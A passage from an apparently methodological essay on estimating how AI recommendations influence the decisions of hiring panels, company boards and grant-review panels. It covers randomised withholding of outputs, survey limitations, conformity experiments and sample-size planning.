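Discussion might have done no more than bring the odd judge out into line with the majority, which leaves accuracy at 84%. At best, a single judge with the right answer always convinced the others, so the panel was wrong only when all three started out wrong:

1 − 0.25³ = 0.98

At worst, a single mistaken judge always prevailed, and the panel was right only when all three started out right:

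0.75³ = 0.42

The effect of discussion on accuracy therefore lies between a loss of 42 percentage points and a gain of 14, and the votes are unanimous throughout this range. In practice, the researcher also wouldn't know that each judge is right 75% of the time alone. If the judges were almost always right on their own, they would usually have agreed without any discussion.

Narrowing the range requires assumptions about how judges form their views and what they want. A structural model expresses these assumptions as equations and excludes explanations that could not have produced the observed votes. Iaryczower, Shi and Shum (2018) use this approach in *Can Words Get in the Way?* to analyse how effective deliberation is in US appeals courts, as Radbruch and Schiprowski note in their review of earlier work. The weakness of any such model is that it relies on a theory of how the unobserved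 discussion works. If judges defer to a senior colleague or trade concessions between cases, a model that omits this behaviour may attribute the resulting votes to the judges' information.

The time a committee takes to decide can be another clue. *Gender Representation and Collective Decision-Making in Expert Committees* (Megalokonomou, 2026) finds that panels with a higher share of female judges take longer to decide, especially in complex cases. Megalokonomou interprets this as a sign of more thorough deliberation. The extra time is greater on panels whose members are used to working together, which makes coordination problems a less likely explanation. But decision time is at best a measure of how much a panel deliberated, and it does not show whose argument won.

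### Adding an AI output to the first ballots

The hiring study has the most useful design for a committee that works with AI, because it starts from recorded individual opinions. The simplest adaptation treats the AI output as one more recommendation. Suppose a hiring panel has three members who each record yes or no, then see an AI recommendation, then talk in private and decide. The regression could be:

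chance of an offer = a + b × (number of yes ballots) + c × (1 if AI recommends an offer, 0 if not)

The coefficient c is the difference in the chance of an offer between candidates the AI system recommends and those it doesn't, given the same number of yes ballots. It can look like the AI system's vote, because if c is as large as b, an AI recommendation goes with the same increase in the chance of an offer as one more member in favour.

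But c equals the AI output's influence only if the ballots capture everything else that connects the recommendation with the decision, which they rarely do. Two yes votes out of three could come from two enthusiasts and a mild sceptic, or from two members who were barely in favour. An AI system that rates strong CVs highly will tend to recommend the first kind of candidate, who would also do better in the discussion without the recommendation. Recording scores instead of yes or no votes reduces the problem, but scores still omit the reasons that members may raise in the meeting.

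Withheld outputs show how much of c comes from common facts. In this invented example, every candidate has two yes ballots:

| AI recommendation | Offers when the panel sees it | Offers when withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 80% | 70% |
| Reject | 50% | 55% |
| Gap | 30 points | 15 points |

As with the parole board's late forecasts, the analyst takes the gap in offer rates between favourable and unfavourable recommendations when the panel saw them, and subtracts the same gap among the withheld cases. If chance determined which recommendations the panel saw, seeing them widened the gap by 15 points. A study without withheld outputs would report the full 30. Favourable recommendations raised the chance of an offer by ten points, and unfavourable ones lowered it by five.

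The comparison between men and women suggests another approach. The company had many interviewers of each gender and assigned them to similar candidates. A funder could randomly assign each application to an AI system or a staff adviser, with all recommendations given to the panel in the same format. If the panel followed one more often than the other, after allowing for how often each agreed with the first ballots, this would be some evidence that the panel gave them different weight. But a well-informed panel would also agree more with the more accurate adviser, so the funder would need to check accuracy. The comparison also wouldn't show how much influence either had, just as the 4.2-point gap doesn't show how much influence the average interviewer had.

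### If members saw the output before their first ballot

All this requires members to vote before they see the AI output. Suppose instead that they read it first. The AI system recommends rejecting 100 applicants, 60 of whom the panel would otherwise have favoured on the first ballot. After reading the recommendations, the panel favours only 40 of them on that ballot. It then follows its first-ballot majority in every case, so the AI output has reduced the number of offers by 20.

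The regression would miss this influence completely. Applicants with the same ballots get the same decision whatever the AI system recommended, so c is zero. The AI output affected the decision only by changing how members voted, and the regression attributes that effect to the members. An analyst might therefore report that the panel relied on its own judgement and gave the AI system no weight.

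The coefficient can even have the wrong sign. Take 100 applicants with three yes ballots and a favourable AI recommendation. Sixty would have received three yes ballots anyway, while the other 40 owe at least one of them to the AI output. Suppose that after discussion the panel makes offers to 95% of the 60 and 70% of the 40, as some members return to their original doubts:

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 70% = 85%

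Applicants with three yes ballots and an unfavourable recommendation earned their support without the AI system's help, so let's say 95% of them get an offer. The coefficient for this group is then −10 points, which would suggest that a favourable recommendation hurts applicants, even though it may have won some of the 40 an offer they wouldn't otherwise have received.

Members can also adapt to a response they expect. In *Gendered Honors*, Cappellari, Colussi and Ovidi (2026) studied graduation committees at an Italian university. A student can receive honours only if the thesis adviser requests them by email before the thesis defence and the whole committee then agrees. Advisers know who is on the committee when they write. In 155 committees for which the researchers obtained the requests, women's disadvantage was larger when men were in the majority, by about six percentage points in requests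 and seven in honours awarded. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that most of the committee's effect appeared before it met. Cappellari and colleagues think advisers made fewer requests for women because they expected less support from mostly male committees.

Comparing requests with awards would therefore suggest that the committee's make-up hardly mattered. This was less of a problem at the consulting company, because interviewers usually didn't know which colleagues were assessing the same candidate, and their recommendations didn't vary with those colleagues' gender. On a panel that routinely follows its AI system, members who haven't seen the score may still guess it from the CV and vote accordingly.

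Sealing the first ballot doesn't help if a member has already asked a chatbot about the applicant or talked to a colleague who has. The company's interviewers had little time to do either, because they met the candidates, entered their recommendations and held the committee meeting on the same day. Members of a grants panel who receive the applications three weeks in advance have plenty of time.

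## Surveys, self-reports and case reports

Asking panel members is the simplest way to find out whether they consulted a chatbot before voting. Much of what we know about AI in boardrooms comes from such questions. People can usually say what they did themselves, but they are much less reliable on what their colleagues did or what changed their own minds.

### What company boards report

The consulting firm Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, surveyed the society's members in March and April 2026 for Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026). The respondents came from 92 public and 14 private companies and were mostly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, so they were reporting on what directors did. The survey asked whether, to their knowledge, their board or its committee members had used AI or generative AI in various meeting-related activities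 in the past six months. Of the 73 people from public companies who answered, 71% were unsure.

This leaves the share of boards that use AI almost completely open. The share would be at most 29% if none of the unsure respondents' boards had used it, and at least 71% if all of them had. The published answers also don't include a "none" option, so a secretary who was certain the board hadn't used AI may have chosen "unsure" or "other", or skipped the question.

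In *Society Members Speak! Board Use of AI* (Morrison, 2026), respondents who knew of some AI use mostly mentioned analysing reports, summarising papers, and preparing questions for management or topics for discussion. Some comments suggested that staff had used AI to prepare the board's papers, rather than directors using it themselves.

Among the public companies, 51% had no board-specific policy on AI, and only 6% monitored company devices or accounts to manage the risk of directors using unapproved tools. Asking directors may therefore be the only way to learn about private use on most boards.

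Birchall's article for the business magazine *Fortune* describes boards using AI without a formal policy and relays examples of how directors and executives use it. One chief executive has an AI system play an activist investor. Some executives create digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult board discussions. In such a rehearsal, AI could influence which arguments an executive brings to the meeting, but the other directors would not see that influence.

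Some of these stories come from the head of Diligent, which sells software to boards and benefits if they think other boards already use AI. The stories show what is possible but not how common it is. Birchall also cites a survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs by Board Intelligence, another seller of board software. 49% of the directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make. This result measures concern about AI's role but is little evidence of how large that role is.

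### The Confluent survey

For *UK bosses can't make decisions without AI*, Confluent commissioned the market research agency 3Gem to survey 200 owners, founders and senior executives of private-sector companies in the second half of 2025. Confluent reports that 62% of respondents use AI to make most of their decisions, 46% now rely more on AI than on their colleagues' advice, and 70% second-guess their own judgement when it conflicts with an AI recommendation.

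Confluent, the survey's sponsor, sells data streaming software, which supplies other systems with up-to-date data. The survey also found that 91% of leaders would feel more confident using AI if it had real-time data. Confluent's commercial interest probably affected which questions the survey asked and which results the company publicised, though it doesn't make the answers false.

The announcement doesn't give the wording of the questions, and accounts of the results differ. Confluent's *Quick Thinking 2.0*, the promotional page for the full report, says that 62% use AI "to make their decisions", without mentioning a majority. DIGIT reports that 46% "would rely on" AI advice over colleagues' advice, which could describe a hypothetical choice rather than a habit. With 200 respondents, the 62% has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way, but the uncertainty about what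 people were agreeing to is probably more serious.

"Using AI to make a decision" could mean letting the AI choose or asking it to summarise last month's sales. An executive who always asks for the summary could truthfully say that they use AI for most decisions, even if the AI has never changed one. People can also second-guess their view without changing it.

Estimates of AI use also depend on who is surveyed. In Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?*, only 18% of the executives said they didn't use AI at all. By contrast, the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, which weighted its survey to represent businesses by size and sector, found that about one business in six used AI. Both results can be right, because the first counts executives and the second counts firms. The government acknowledges that its survey can't detect "shadow" use, where staff use AI without their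 employer's approval.

Surveys can produce very different answers even about a specific use of AI. Wilkins, in *Study Finds That Execs Are Already Outsourcing Their Thinking to AI*, notes that 27% of Confluent's respondents used AI for hiring and firing decisions, whereas an earlier report found that 64% of business leaders consulted it about dismissals. The gap is more likely to reflect who answered and what they were asked than a sudden loss of interest in AI.

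In Confluent's survey, 65% of respondents said decision-making had become less collaborative since they adopted AI. An executive who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague may decide differently because they never hear the colleague's objection, whatever the chatbot says. But the respondents were also under growing time pressure, which could reduce consultation even without AI. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports that 92% said senior decisions had become faster over the past three years.

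### Why people misjudge AI's influence on them

People who are asked whether an AI output changed their decision have to guess what they would have decided without it. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested how well people make this guess.

Researchers asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got some answers in favor and some against. They then recruited 1,851 US residents online and gave each a randomly chosen answer and a version of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge. Some participants were told that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral adviser.

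Participants found the sacrifice more acceptable when the advice favoured it, and knowing that the advice came from ChatGPT made little difference. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

The 80% alone doesn't show that people underestimated the influence of the advice. Suppose 50% of participants would approve of the sacrifice without advice, 60% approve after advice in favour and 40% after advice against. If the advice pushes nobody in the opposite direction, it has changed the judgement of only 10% of participants. If 20% say it changed theirs, that is more than enough to account for the effect.

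The better evidence comes from the judgements that participants said they would have made without the advice. If the people who were influenced had been the ones to admit it, undoing their changes would bring approval back to 50% in both groups. Instead, these judgements still differed according to the advice participants had read. The difference was about as large as in their actual judgements in three of the four comparisons, and was clearly smaller only for advice attributed to a human adviser on the bridge version. Many participants had evidently adopted the advice as their own opinion.

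The analysis covers only the 767 people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. They presumably read the advice more carefully than the others did, so the effect may be smaller among people who only skim an AI output. Everyone received advice, so the experiment compares opposite recommendations rather than decisions made with and without advice. A follow-up, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), found that ChatGPT's advice influenced some decisions about as much as expert advice did but had no effect on others.

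Krügel and colleagues also asked participants whether the others would have made the same judgement without advice. Only 67% thought so, compared with the 80% who said this of themselves. A survey of a board may therefore find more AI influence if it asks directors about their colleagues than if it asks them about themselves.

### Public agreement and private belief

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared pressure from an AI system with pressure from a group. At a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, 165 people judged 18 moral dilemmas. A control group answered without outside influence. The others first heard answers that mostly went against common moral views. These came either from people on a video call who were secretly working with the researchers or from recordings presented as an AI system. For some participants, the supposed AI system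 also gave a sentence or two of reasons. Everyone answered aloud and then on a private form.

| Source of the answers | Deviation score (lower means more conformity) | Spoken and private answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 1.12 | 56% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

Venerina and colleagues conclude that AI with reasons influenced people about as much as a human majority did. The evidence is thin because each group had only about 40 people. The gap of 0.11 between the two has a plausible range from about −0.19 to 0.40, and the upper end is almost as large as the gap between the human majority and AI without reasons. The paper describes the score as the distance from answers based on the control group, which is confusing because a low score would then mean that people had resisted the pressure. The reference is presumably the scripted answers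 instead.

The difference between spoken and private answers is much clearer. People often went along with the group aloud and wrote down something else, but hardly anyone did this with the AI system. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI system changed participants' minds when it gave reasons. However, spoken and private answers also matched when it gave no reasons and had less effect, so a match may only mean that people felt no need to please a machine. If the inference is right, a secret ballot would remove much of the pressure from colleagues but little of the AI system's influence.

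Interviewed afterwards, a participant who had heard the AI system's reasons admitted there was "something of a hint" in them, but said, "I felt that the authorship was mine." Both statements can be sincere, because people who think an argument through and accept it have good reason to regard the conclusion as their own, even if they would not have reached it without the AI system.

### Who gets the credit

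Chiang and colleagues asked participants in their COMPAS experiment to divide the credit for each correct prediction, and the blame for each wrong one, on a pie chart. People who had decided alone gave COMPAS about 45% of the credit and kept 55%. Group members gave it about 32%, kept 34% and gave their teammates 34%.

To compare the two, Chiang and colleagues divided each figure by an equal share, which they set at one half for individuals and one third for group members. COMPAS received 0.89 of an equal share from individuals and 0.96 from group members, so groups gave it more on this scale, although its raw percentage was smaller. The one-third share counts all teammates as one party. If three people and COMPAS were counted separately, an equal share would be 25%, so the average of 32% that group members gave COMPAS looks rather high.

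The difference in credit came mainly from cases in which COMPAS was right. Groups and individuals didn't differ reliably in how much they blamed it for wrong decisions. The statistical test treats about 1,100 answers as independent observations, although each participant gave several, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks.

These shares of credit don't measure influence. A participant who had already reached the same conclusion as COMPAS might give it some of the credit, as people do with a colleague who had the same idea, even though comparing the decision with and without COMPAS would show no influence. Participants also already knew whether the decision had been right, which may have affected how much credit they wanted to claim.

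In a survey by the research company GWI, 56% of UK business leaders said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading, according to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*. This figure may overstate AI's influence, because some of them might have made the same mistake anyway, and AI is a convenient thing to blame.

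### An Austrian shoe company

Case reports describe the discussion in more detail than a survey can. For *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, Stadler and Reeves (2025) spent about a year with Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool shoes with revenue of $85 million. Starting in October 2023, they brought ChatGPT into its executive meetings while the company was deciding whether to close its Austrian factory, outsource all production and enter the US market.

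The researchers tried three ways of using ChatGPT. In the first, they gave it the agenda and shared its suggestions as each item came up. In the second, they wrote prompts during the meeting in response to what the executives said. In the third, they used it after meetings to answer the executives' remaining questions, either entering the questions unchanged or using their own judgement to steer a longer conversation. After each trial, they interviewed the two brothers who run the company.

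The brothers found ChatGPT's answers commonplace when the researchers only typed in the agenda or a question, but very useful when an experienced strategist guided it. After decades together, the executives could almost finish each other's sentences. To the researchers' surprise, they liked the interruptions because these made them stop and think.

Stadler and Reeves compared different ways of using ChatGPT but had no comparable meetings without it, so they can't show that it changed any of the company's decisions. The strategist may deserve much of the credit for the guided version, and a human visitor who kept interrupting might have helped just as much. When the executives discussed what else they could make from their wool, ChatGPT suggested blankets, which they had already considered, so a transcript would include an AI suggestion that wasn't new to them.

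The most revealing episode came before an announcement, when ChatGPT gave the executives a broad list of points to address but omitted the legal implications, and nobody raised them. Stadler and Reeves think the executives might normally have done so, but had begun to trust the lists to be complete. They can't be sure, since executives also forget things without AI. Still, this kind of influence is plausible, and a search for repeated AI arguments would miss it because it comes from an omission.

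A case study of one company can show that something like this may happen, but not how often. Giesswein was also unusually willing to take part. Its chief executive agreed to the experiment because he expected "balanced and structured support", and he and his brother then judged whether it had worked. Reeves chairs the BCG Henderson Institute, which belongs to a consulting firm, and the finding that ChatGPT works best with a skilled adviser suits that firm's business interests.

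### What to ask members

Interviews are most useful when interviewers ask about events. "Did you ask a chatbot about this application?" is easier to answer accurately than "Did AI influence your vote?" Interviews are also one of the few ways to learn about AI use that was never recorded. Aalto University's *Public shaming and stigma prevent business leaders from leveraging artificial intelligence* describes Natalia Vuori's study of seven management teams at three companies, which drew on 78 interviews and 18 observed meetings. As the title suggests, managers may have reason to hide their use of AI from colleagues.

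Where AI use carries a stigma or breaks a rule, an admission is fairly strong evidence, because people have little reason to invent it. A denial is much weaker evidence. In a company that wants to look modern, executives may exaggerate their use, so a claim of use may be weaker evidence than a denial.

Interviews can also help trace where an argument came from. Suppose a grants panel rejects an application because its sample is too small. In separate interviews, three members say they first heard this objection from the same colleague, who says she got it from a chatbot. None of the three could have reported the AI influence alone, but combining the four accounts traces the objection to the chatbot. The accounts don't show that the panel would otherwise have funded the application, since another member might have noticed the small sample. People may also misremember and credit the objection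 to whoever argued it most forcefully.

Once an experiment has measured an effect, members' accounts can suggest why it occurred. In the Russian experiment, participants who heard the AI system's answers without reasons often dismissed the answers as an undertrained machine's errors, which may explain why those answers had less effect. If withholding outputs shows that a high score raises an application's chance of funding by ten percentage points, members may recall that the chair always reads out the score before anyone speaks. The panel could then have the chair read it out after everyone has spoken in some meetings and see whether the effect shrinks.

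## Designing a study that allows for private discussion

A study of a grants panel can use both withheld AI outputs and interviews, but the funder has to withhold some outputs from the start. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, the committee members who decided on papers saw an AI review of every fully reviewed paper. As a result, there are no similar decisions made without an AI review to compare with theirs.

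For a panel of five scientists who decide by majority, the study could run as follows:

1. The AI system produces a recommendation to fund or reject every application. The funder stores the recommendations where neither the members nor the staff who run the meeting can open them.
2. Each member reads the applications and casts a first sealed ballot on each.
3. A computer picks half of the applications at random, balancing the two halves so that they have similar first ballots. Members see the AI output for one half only.
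4. Members spend the same extra time on every application, with or without an output, and cast a second sealed ballot in the same sitting.
5. The panel discusses the applications wherever and however it likes, and nobody records it.
6. The panel votes on whether each application deserves a grant.
7. Once the decisions are final, an interviewer asks some of the members about applications from both halves.

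The funder should also publish its main outcome and analysis plan beforehand and commit to releasing the results whatever they are. Stafford (2026) includes both steps in his definition of a funder experiment. The main outcome is whether the panel's decision matches the AI recommendation. The share of applications approved would be a poor choice because it can stay the same even when the AI changes decisions, as the Wisconsin bail trial shows. In data from Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the risk assessment, but seeing the assessment raised the judge's agreement with its recommendation from 69.9% to 75.5%.

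### What each comparison measures

Suppose the study gives these results, where the first two rows show what the panel would have decided if it had simply counted the ballots:

| Share matching the AI recommendation | Output withheld | Output shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on the first ballot | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Majority on the second ballot | 51% | 65% | 14 points |
| Final vote | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

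The first row is a check that the two halves were alike before anyone saw an output. The second row shows that reading the output had an influence of 14 points. Extra time to think can't explain this difference, because members took a second look at every application. The total influence, measured at the final vote, was 10 points, so discussion reduced the output's influence by 4 points, perhaps because members talked one another out of following bad recommendations.

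The study can measure the total without a record of the discussion because chance decides which outputs members see before they start talking. On average, the two halves have equally strong applications and the same alliances and pre-meetings among members. They differ only in the output and in whatever members do because of it. If a member retells the AI system's argument at breakfast and wins two votes, those votes count towards the total. The total also reflects cases where the others dismiss the argument. However, the study can't identify which conversations mattered.

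The contribution of discussion is harder to estimate precisely than the total. If discussion reverses the second-ballot majority in a fifth of cases, a study with 390 applications in each half would estimate this contribution to within about six points, so it couldn't distinguish the four points in the example from zero.

### How many applications it takes

Researchers commonly plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, the number of applications needed in each half is roughly:

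(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.10² = 384

A slightly more conservative formula gives 388, so the study needs about 390 applications in each half, or 780 altogether. If the panel meets three times a year and considers 40 applications each time, the study will take six and a half years.

Large funders receive enough applications for a study, but not all of them reach a panel. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) used four open UKRI funding calls that attracted between 282 and 752 proposals each. Proposals with low scores from the initial reviewers never reached the panel.

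Ten points may also be optimistic. The effect on agreement in Wisconsin was 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. Detecting the same rise on a grants panel would take about 990 applications in each half, which the panel would need more than 16 years to collect. The Wisconsin analysis could draw on 1,891 cases from a single year because a bail judge decides several a day.

The study could be shorter if its main analysis covered only the applications whose outcome is still open after the first ballot. Suppose these make up a third of all applications and account for the whole ten-point average effect. The effect among them is then 30 points, and fewer than 40 open applications in each half are enough to detect a rise from 50% to 80%. The panel would see that many in about two years. However, an AI output may also overturn a unanimous first ballot, for instance if it includes evidence that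 somebody has already done the proposed study. It would therefore be better to randomise all applications and declare in advance that the main analysis covers the open ones.

Another solution is to pool several panels or funders. RoRI's *GRAIL* page mentions AFIRE, a project run by the research institute that helps funders design experiments with AI.

### When members consult AI anyway

The funder can withhold its own AI output, but it can't stop members from asking a chatbot at home. They might even be more likely to do so when they notice that an application has no official output. Suppose this happens for 30% of the withheld applications and has the same effect as the official output. The share of matching decisions in the withheld half rises to 53%:

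0.50 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.53

The measured effect shrinks from ten points to seven. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. The study therefore needs about twice as many applications, roughly 800 in each half, which would take the panel 13 years of meetings.

If the funder knew the exposure rate, it could recover the original effect by dividing 7 by 0.70. The interviews can provide a rough estimate of that rate. If members report private AI use for 18 of 60 randomly chosen withheld applications, the true rate could plausibly be between 18% and 42%, which would put the corrected effect between 8.6 and 12 points. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in the seven points themselves. Members may also hide their use, and if a private chatbot gives a different recommendation, the correction doesn't work at all.

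The uncorrected figure of seven points is still a useful estimate of what the official output adds on a panel whose members already use chatbots, which may be what a funder deciding whether to buy the system wants to know.

A trial at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, shows another way to check exposure. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes how the organisers randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to a conservative policy on AI use and 912 to a permissive one. They ran a subset of the reviews through an AI-text detector to compare use in the two groups. A panel could do the same with members' written comments, though such detectors have their usual limits. The ICML trial included only reviewers who were willing to work under either policy. If a grants panel recruited the same way, the members most attached to their chatbots might stay out of the study, and exposure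 would look lower than it is.

### Lessons carried between applications

As on the Pennsylvania parole board, committee members may use what they learn from the AI outputs they see to judge applications that come without an output, which would make the measured influence too small.

Raji and Liu's *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* describes a different problem. People may follow recommendations more readily when they see them often, so a trial that shows half of the outputs could underestimate the effect of showing them all. Suppose the AI recommendation contradicts the panel's own view on 30% of applications, and the panel's willingness to follow it is 20% plus 0.4 times the share of outputs it sees:

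half shown: (0.20 + 0.40 × 0.5) × 30 = 12 points

all shown: (0.20 + 0.40 × 1) × 30 = 18 points

The trial can also overestimate the effect of full use if members tire of warnings and follow a smaller share of them as the number grows. Raji and Liu applied such models to the Wisconsin data and found that the design could change the estimated effect up to tenfold for one group of arrestees. They assumed in the simulation how judges behave, so the result shows how much that behaviour could matter but is not evidence that judges behave that way.

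The Wisconsin researchers tested for spillover in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* by checking whether the judge's decisions depended on how many cases had come with an assessment on the previous hearing date. They found no sign of it, but their simulation showed that the test could reliably detect only a large effect, one that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. Raji and Liu add that the test keeps the overall share of cases with an assessment fixed, so it can't detect whether a judge responds to that share.

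One remedy is to randomise whole meetings, so that members see either every output or none. This is expensive because decisions in the same meeting tend to resemble one another. With 40 applications per meeting and a correlation of just 0.05 between decisions in the same meeting, the required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.95

The study then needs about 1,150 applications in each arm, or 58 meetings in total. A funder with 20 similar panels could hold that many in a year, but one panel would need 19 years. Members who attend both kinds of meeting could still carry lessons from one to the other, so ideally each panel would stay in one arm. But then lasting differences between panels make the estimate less precise.

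Randomising by application has a further problem when the number of grants is fixed. Suppose the AI system recommends all 40 applications, members see its recommendations for half of them, and the panel has ten grants to give. Without any AI outputs, each half would get five grants. If the visible recommendations move two grants, the halves get seven and three, a difference of 20 percentage points in success rate. But the visible half gained only ten points, and showing members all 40 recommendations would not increase the number of grants. Members should therefore vote on whether each application deserves a grant before anyone applies the budget. UKRI panels do something similar when they agree on a score for each application without knowing the funding cut-off, as Thelwall and colleagues explain. Members may still compare applications, but giving one a high score doesn't require giving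 another a low one.

For a single panel, randomising by application is the only realistic choice. The result measures the influence of an output on a panel that sees outputs for half of its applications. A funder with many panels can do better by giving some panels outputs for all of their applications, some for half and some for none. If applications without outputs fare differently on the panels that see half than on the panels that see none, what members learn from the outputs they see is probably affecting how they judge other applications.

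### Noise between panels

If two panels reviewed the same applications and only one saw the AI output, their disagreements could not all be attributed to the AI, because equally qualified panels often disagree without it. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ran the 2014 test in which two committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and repeated it in 2021 with a random tenth of its submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports 203 disagreements on 882 papers in the second test, or 23%. Deciding at random with the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreements on 35%.

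About half of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021 would have been rejected by the other. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite conclusions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) estimate in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that, after adjusting for harsh and generous reviewers, about half of the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions particular to one reviewer. Conference committees differ from grants panels, but Stafford says in *Distributed Peer Review* that researchers working with the Dutch research council also found that agreement between two panels that saw the same proposals was only slightly better than chance.

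So if a panel with the AI output rejects an application and a panel without it approves the same one, that difference is almost no evidence about the output's effect. Over many applications, noise doesn't bias the comparison if the ones that come with an output are chosen at random. The figure of 390 already accounts for this noise, because the formula uses all the variation in yes-or-no decisions, whatever its source.

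Two panels can even make the study shorter. Suppose both judge every application, chance decides which of them sees the output, and they disagree on 30% of applications. The number needed to detect a ten-point effect is then:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 − 0.10²) / 0.10² = 227

That is far fewer than 780, because comparing two decisions on the same application removes much of the variation between applications. The panels would make about 450 decisions in total, so the design also saves work. The panels must not discuss the applications with each other, and this could be hard to ensure in a small field.

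### Ballots and fairness

Two written ballots may make members stick to their first opinions. Both halves of the study use the same ballots, so the comparison stays fair, but the result may understate the output's influence on a panel that doesn't vote beforehand. The funder could skip the ballots in some randomly chosen meetings and see whether the total influence is larger there. Few studies would have enough cases to settle this, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many cases as detecting one effect of the same size.

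The concern is smaller where early scoring is already routine. UKRI panellists give each application a preliminary score before they meet, so a study could use that score as the first ballot. Some UKRI panels also use these scores to drop weak applications without discussion. The funder should therefore keep every randomised application in the analysis, including those the panel never discusses. Otherwise it could miss cases in which the AI output kept an application off the agenda.

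Applicants may object that chance determines what the panel reads about them. The main argument that random withholding is fair is that nobody knows before the study which half is better off. That argument would weaken if good evidence showed that the output improves decisions. The funder should tell applicants about the study in the call for proposals. At NeurIPS, the call for papers mentioned that the organisers would run randomised experiments, and an ethics board approved the 2021 study in advance.

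NeurIPS also protected authors by accepting a paper if either committee wanted it, unless it had a fatal flaw. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that this added 92 papers and raised the acceptance rate from 24.6% to 25.6%. Extra grants would cost a funder more, but it could set aside money for a second panel to reconsider narrowly rejected applications from both halves. The study would use only the first decision. Ideally, the first panel wouldn't know about the second chance, since it might otherwise reject borderline applications more readily. The NeurIPS committees didn't know which papers were being reviewed twice.

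### Simulated panels

Real trials are slow, so some researchers would like to simulate the panel. In *Silicon Reviewers*, Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj propose a "grant simulation machine" in which AI agents learn from past evaluations to imitate expert reviewers. A funder could then test changes, such as partial lotteries or panels with different members, at little cost.

They plan to validate the agents against real decisions, but their abstract gives no result from such a test. The 85% accuracy it mentions comes from earlier work on simulating individuals. Even if that figure applied to panel members, it would be too low. If each simulated member voted like the real one 85% of the time, with independent errors, the simulation would reproduce 97% of a five-member panel's unanimous decisions but only 71% of its three-to-two decisions. An AI output is most likely to change the close decisions,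 and a 29% error rate on those could easily hide a ten-point effect.

The evidence on grants is less encouraging than the 85% figure. Thelwall and colleagues compared scores from Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, with UKRI panellists' preliminary scores. The average correlation between the model's scores and an individual panellist's was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two panellists. The model saw only part of each application and was not trained on past scores, and larger or newer models may do better. Still, agents would have to improve a lot before they could stand in for particular people.

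Private discussion is a more basic obstacle. The UKRI data included preliminary scores but not the final scores that panels agreed on after discussion, because of restrictions in UKRI's systems. A simulation trained on such data could learn what members thought before the meeting, but not how the meeting changed their minds. Adding the final decisions would help only a little, since very different conversations can lead to the same vote. If the past panels had no AI outputs, their records also contain no examples of members believing an output, repeating it to others or laughing at it outside the meeting.

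The agents would fill this gap with their own habits. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025), a survey of research on AI in science, warns that groups of simulated reviewers reproduce the social pressures of human peer review and may amplify them. In the hiring experiment, GPT-4o gave in almost completely to eight simulated colleagues, which suggests how far this could go. Renganathan and colleagues themselves accept that AI may miss dynamics that emerge only in a group.

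A simulation can still help plan the real study. *Designing grant-review panels for better funding decisions*, by Feliciani, Morreau and colleagues, uses a conventional computer model of a panel, based on a national science funder's procedures, to examine how grading affects the correctness of the panel's choices. A funder could use a similar model to generate thousands of artificial meetings with a ten-point effect and some private chatbot use built in, then check how often the planned analysis finds the effect.
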